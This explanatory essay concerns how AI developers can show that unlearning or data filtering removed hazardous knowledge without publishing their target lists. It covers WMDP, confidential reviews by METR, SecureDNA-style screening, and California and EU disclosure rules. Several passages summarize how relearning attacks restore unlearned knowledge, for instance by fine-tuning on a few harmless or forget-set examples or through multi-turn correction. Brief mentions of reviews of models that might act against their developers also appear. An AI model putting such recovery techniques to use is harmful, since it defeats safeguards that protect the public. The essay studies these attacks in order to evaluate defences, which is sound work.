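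Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found an even larger difference on TOFU's invented authors. They measured how readily a model reproduced forgotten answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model unlearned with RMU scored 0.05. Training on retained data raised the score to 0.12, and adding forget-set data raised it to 0.76. Sondej and Yang consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the whole forget set, but their objection holds only while the developer keeps the set private.

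However, results from Łucki and colleagues show that the forget set isn't always necessary. RMU's biology score recovered to 62.4% with a few examples from the forget set and to 61.6% with ten from outside it.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied which harmless data bring unlearned knowledge back. In an earlier benchmark, data on a related topic had worked best, but larger datasets had also received more training. When Yoon and colleagues gave each dataset the same amount of training and recorded its best result, most of the advantage disappeared. In one test on Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

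They found that the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic. In a test on TOFU, they made a model unlearn the names of some authors. Training it on questions with the same wording about other authors restored the names more reliably than training it on different questions about the same authors. In the Pellworth example, opening dates from another town could do more to restore the bakery's date than a history of the bakery. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, though, and research papers in a forget set don't share a single form. The researchers also found that rewording the forget set in varied ways before unlearning it partly fixes the problem.

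A person may therefore be able to undo weak unlearning by training the model on harmless data, without knowing what the developer removed, and a customer could do it by accident. A leaked forget set would still help them decide what to ask afterward. It could matter more with the more resistant methods, because harmless data would not be enough to restore the knowledge.

### Models that users cannot retrain

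Some researchers accept that unlearning may not have to remove knowledge completely. Ren and colleagues say that privacy law may demand real removal, while suppressing a model's output may be enough for harmful knowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that information is hard to reach. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU's designers had in mind users who cannot see or change the weights. Most users of a closed commercial model can't do either, so most of the relearning evidence doesn't apply to them.

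This is a fair defense of suppression in closed models, but it has gaps. Sondej and colleagues point out that some companies let customers train a model through an online service without giving them its weights. If harmless data can undo the unlearning, the company would have to test each model again after the customer had trained it, not just check the customer's data for hazardous material.

Conversation alone can sometimes recover part of the knowledge too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) gave unlearned models a chance to correct their answers to WMDP's biology questions. In one version of the test, the models typically got about 70% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement is much smaller than relearning can achieve, but it requires only text access to the model.

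Suppression can also make an attacker's job harder, but how much harder depends on the method. Someone who can train the model needs only ten unrelated examples to get around RMU, so it adds very little work. The newest methods would probably add more, although the published tests used much less training than a determined group could carry out.

If someone stole a closed model's weights, unlearning would offer better protection than a safety classifier, but the thief could retrain the model, and suppression is weakest against retraining. Theft of a filtered model would be less dangerous because the thief would have to supply the missing texts. A company that relies on unlearning should at least store the forget set separately from the model, so that a single theft doesn't include both.

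## Whether removal can be checked without publishing the list

A company that keeps its forget set secret still has to persuade other people that the removal worked. How much they need to see depends on what they want to know. A tester can check whether a model has lost its knowledge of beekeeping by asking it good questions about bees, which don't have to come from the developer. Somebody has to look at the developer's records to confirm that it deleted the documents it claims to have deleted. The list itself needs to be read only if someone wants to judge whether it is sensible and free of entries like Apple's ten people named Zhang, and a reviewer bound to secrecy could do that instead of the public.

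### WMDP's private questions

A test for hazardous knowledge also shows readers which knowledge is hazardous, so Li and colleagues had to decide how much of WMDP to publish. They asked experts to flag any question that seemed sensitive and immediately dropped every flagged question. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then assessed whether publication complied with US export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods. The team published the remaining questions, but O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have to apply for the biology forget set.

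The team also turned 122 of the rejected biology questions into a private test. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with RMU. In the paper, Li and colleagues conclude that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. In their announcement, they go further and state that unlearning the public proxy material "successfully removes model knowledge" on both sets.

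The model lost the ability to answer even questions that experts had thought too sensitive to publish, and the proxy approach depends on this result. If it holds generally, anyone can test a removal method on the public questions and learn something about the private ones. Readers can see only the result, so they have to trust the team's choice of private questions and its scoring.

The evidence comes from one fairly small model, one unlearning method and a short test. If a model's true accuracy is 31%, its score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about

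$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{122}} \approx 0.08$$

or 8 percentage points. Chance can't explain a drop of around 30 points, but it could hide a modest difference between the two sets.

RMU may also have made the proxy look better than it is. RMU disrupts a model's handling of a whole subject, including introductory virology, so it would probably lower scores on almost any set of virology questions. A more selective method might remove only what the public questions cover. In the beekeeping example, a model could fail every public question about hives and honey and still know how to introduce a new queen. Developers want more selective methods because they do less damage to ordinary science. But as those methods improve, the public questions could become a worse guide, so somebody would have to repeat the private test for each new method.

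Some subjects may be missing from both tests. Li and colleagues say they could not list every area of sensitive biology in a public benchmark, so they chose areas where disclosure was unlikely to add much risk. The private questions came from the same project and would also leave out any topic too sensitive to write about at all. Both tests may also share flaws in how the questions are written, such as correct answers that tend to be the longest.

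A low score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Li and colleagues themselves suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three of the model's layers. In later experiments, further training brought back most of the knowledge that the public questions test, and the private questions would probably show the same recovery. A private test can therefore check how a model answers today, but to find out how lasting the removal is, the tester would have to train the model further and run the test again.

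Keeping test questions private is useful even if publishing them would not be dangerous, because a developer who has never seen them cannot adjust a model to fail those particular questions.

### What the Deep Ignorance team released

O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents their filter removed. They expected the release to do little harm because the project dealt only with proxy knowledge, used existing datasets and benchmarks or material derived from them, and introduced no new attacks. The models were also weaker than other open models of similar size. The team described withholding the documents as a precaution and named no specific danger in them.

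Since the release includes both filtered and unfiltered models, anyone with suitable hardware can compare them and train them further to see whether the effects of filtering last, without applying for access or signing anything. Users still have to trust that the team trained the models as described. The team hoped other researchers would also use the models to study how missing knowledge is reflected inside a network, which nobody understands well.

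The team acknowledges that if outside testers fail to recover the knowledge, a better attempt might still succeed. Each failed attempt makes the claim of removal more credible, particularly if the testers had a strong incentive to succeed, but no number of failures proves it.

A company that sells its models could hardly do the same. An unfiltered version of a leading model would contain the knowledge the filter kept out, and it would be at least as capable as the models already available. The company could instead publish tests on small research models, as Chen and colleagues did at Anthropic. Readers would then have to trust that the company uses a similar filter on its commercial models and that the filter works as well at a much larger scale.

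### Reviewers who promise secrecy

A reviewer who agrees to confidentiality can read material withheld from the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, has carried out several such reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted version of the report from Anthropic and discussed the redactions in the public version. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

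A reviewer can tell readers whether redacted material matters without disclosing it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

A company can have the right to veto a review as well as redact it. Anthropic had both rights over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

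These reviews covered models that might act against their developers' wishes and the automation of AI research, and none examined a target list. But a similar review of a list seems feasible. Someone who read a list of 400 beekeeping questions could report that 12 had nothing to do with bees and that the developer had agreed to remove them, without revealing the other 388. The public would learn how many errors the reviewer found and what the developer did about them, but would have to trust the reviewer's judgment about which entries were errors. A biology list would need a specialist reviewer, and specialists are among the people best able to misuse such a list.

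Reviewers could also look for failures that a published list would not reveal. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier and revised its risk assessment for known chemical and biological weapons. If its own staff missed the gap for that long, outsiders had little chance of finding it. The target list would have shown which subjects Anthropic meant to block, but not whether the classifier was blocking them.

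To find such a failure, a reviewer needs more than the documents a company chooses to share. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have. Wider access makes it harder for a company to hide a problem, but it also gives thieves another organization to target. In an August 2026 security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models in March, and tried and failed to reach internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterward.

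In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where measurement methods aren't settled and companies rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Claims about removal are easier to check. If a developer claims that its model scores no better than chance on a private test after a stated amount of further training, a reviewer can run the test. But researchers haven't agreed on how much further training a model should withstand, so a reviewer who reports only that the removal was "adequate" tells readers little. The reviewer should also publish the type of test, the amount of training and the score.

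### Access by application

Medical researchers have long shared sensitive data in tiers. In dbGaP, a database of genetic studies run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), anyone can read what a study was about and what it measured. A researcher who wants data on individual participants has to apply to a committee, explain the project and accept rules for protecting the data. Once approved, the researcher can check the study's findings against the data.

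The boundary between the tiers has moved. In 2008, researchers showed that summary statistics could reveal whether a particular person had taken part in a study, and the NIH removed those statistics from public view. It made most of them public again in 2018, after concluding that the risk was low. Summary figures about a filter could also reveal more than the developer expected, and the developer could not take back copies that people had already saved.

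The access rules for WMDP's biology forget set work in a similar way, although the material is only a proxy. Researchers who get the set can repeat published experiments on the same texts, while everyone else can read the results. The organization that grants access has to judge the applicants. Li and colleagues discuss this problem with giving approved users an unrestricted model. Developers would need to verify these users' identities and, with more difficulty, their intentions, much as banks have to know their customers.

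Approval also can't stop someone from passing on a copy later, so the risk grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking a list, the chance that at least one of $n$ readers leaks it is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

If each reader of the real list independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with three readers and 39% with fifty. The 1% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of readers, which is a reason to give proxy material to many researchers and the real list to very few. Those few should probably include someone the developer did not choose, since a company could otherwise pick reviewers unlikely to object.

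### Checking DNA orders against a secret list

Companies that make DNA to order have had to show that they screen for dangerous sequences, but without revealing what they look for. For a long time, the evidence was weak. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a company had to demonstrate that it could screen orders before joining the industry's main consortium, but it did not have to be retested afterward.

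*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, which puts into practice much of what Esvelt, one of its designers, proposed in 2018. SecureDNA compares an order with a list of hazards without revealing either to the side that holds the other. It uses a secret key to turn short pieces of DNA from both into codes. Separate computers called keyservers hold the key. If the system used a standard formula without a key, someone could work out the codes for all possible pieces and look up the ones on the list.

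Let $x$ be a number that represents one piece of an order. The DNA company picks a random number $r$ and sends the keyservers $x^r$, which tells them nothing about $x$. They raise it to the power of their secret key $k$ and send it back, and the company then undoes its own step:

$$\left(\left(x^{r}\right)^{k}\right)^{1/r} = x^{k}$$

With small numbers, if $x$ is 5, $r$ is 2 and $k$ is 3, the company sends 25 and gets back 15,625. The square root is 125, or $5^3$. The real calculation uses arithmetic that makes it impractical to work backward to the key. The company then sends $x^k$ to a database that holds the hazards in the same coded form, and the database returns whether there is a match.

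No single keyserver has the whole key. In the example that Baum and colleagues give, there are five keyservers and any three can do the calculation together, so the system still works if two are offline. Their shares of the key change regularly, and a thief would have to break into three of them between changes. If each had a 1% chance of a break-in during that time, the chance of losing the key would be about

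$$\binom{5}{3} \times 0.01^3 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. It would be higher if all five ran the same faulty software, because the break-ins would no longer be independent.

The DNA company learns whether the order matches a hazard. The database's operator learns roughly how long the order is and whether it matches, but not the sequence. The company also gets a signed, dated statement of how many pieces the system checked and which version of the list it used. It can show this statement to a regulator, who then doesn't have to see the list or the customer's order. Laboratories with permission to work on restricted material can get a certificate that lets their orders through.

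Baum and colleagues tested the system on about 67 million base pairs (units of DNA length) from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. More than 99% of the sequences passed. Every sequence the system rejected was closely related to the hazard it matched, so there were no random false alarms. The test measured how often the system stopped harmless orders, and could not show how many hazardous ones it might miss.

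As in Esvelt's proposal, SecureDNA's designers intended that nobody should know the whole list, not even the people who run the system. But Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2026) write in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* that a curator knows the readable list, and that the foundation behind SecureDNA generates the key and is at the top of the certificate system. Users therefore still have to trust some people, though far fewer than if every DNA company held a copy.

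The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important overall, because public documents already describe most known hazards. The team thinks secrecy matters more for the relatively few new hazards that are not yet widely known. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy an important goal, and they point out that a much simpler design would be enough if it were not. They also found a security weakness, partly by studying the published source code, and did not need the list of hazards to do so. The SecureDNA team has since fixed it. This is good evidence that outsiders can improve a safeguard when its design is public, even if its entries are secret, as the comparison with cryptography would suggest.

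A filter for text can't rely on exact matches in this way, but developers could adapt the signed statement. Before training, a developer could publish a code calculated from its target list and a long random number. The random number would keep anyone from testing guesses against the code. A reviewer later given the list and the number could recalculate the code and confirm that the developer had not altered the list for the review. The reviewer would still need to examine the training records to check that the developer had used the list to filter its data.

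### What the rules let developers withhold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. Developers may make the redactions needed to protect public safety, national security, their own cybersecurity or their trade secrets, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

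The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on a regulator. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office their full safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, except anything national security law requires them to withhold. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and may leave out details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code also generally calls for independent evaluators to test the riskiest models.

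A Californian reader should therefore learn why something is missing, while the European regulator should be able to read most of the missing material. Both sets of rules protect commercial secrets as well as public safety, and a company could be tempted to describe an embarrassing detail as a dangerous one. In California, investigators can at least compare the stated reason with the unredacted text. Companies also set their own rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, published in redacted form, covers recent changes to the company's safety policy, including the scope of redactions.

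Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish its target list, or even to include it in the documents it may redact. A company could describe its filtering in general terms, give the regulator everything required and still be the only one to have read the entries. The independent evaluators in the European code test how a model behaves, so they could find that it refuses to discuss queen bees without learning whether the developer intended the refusal.
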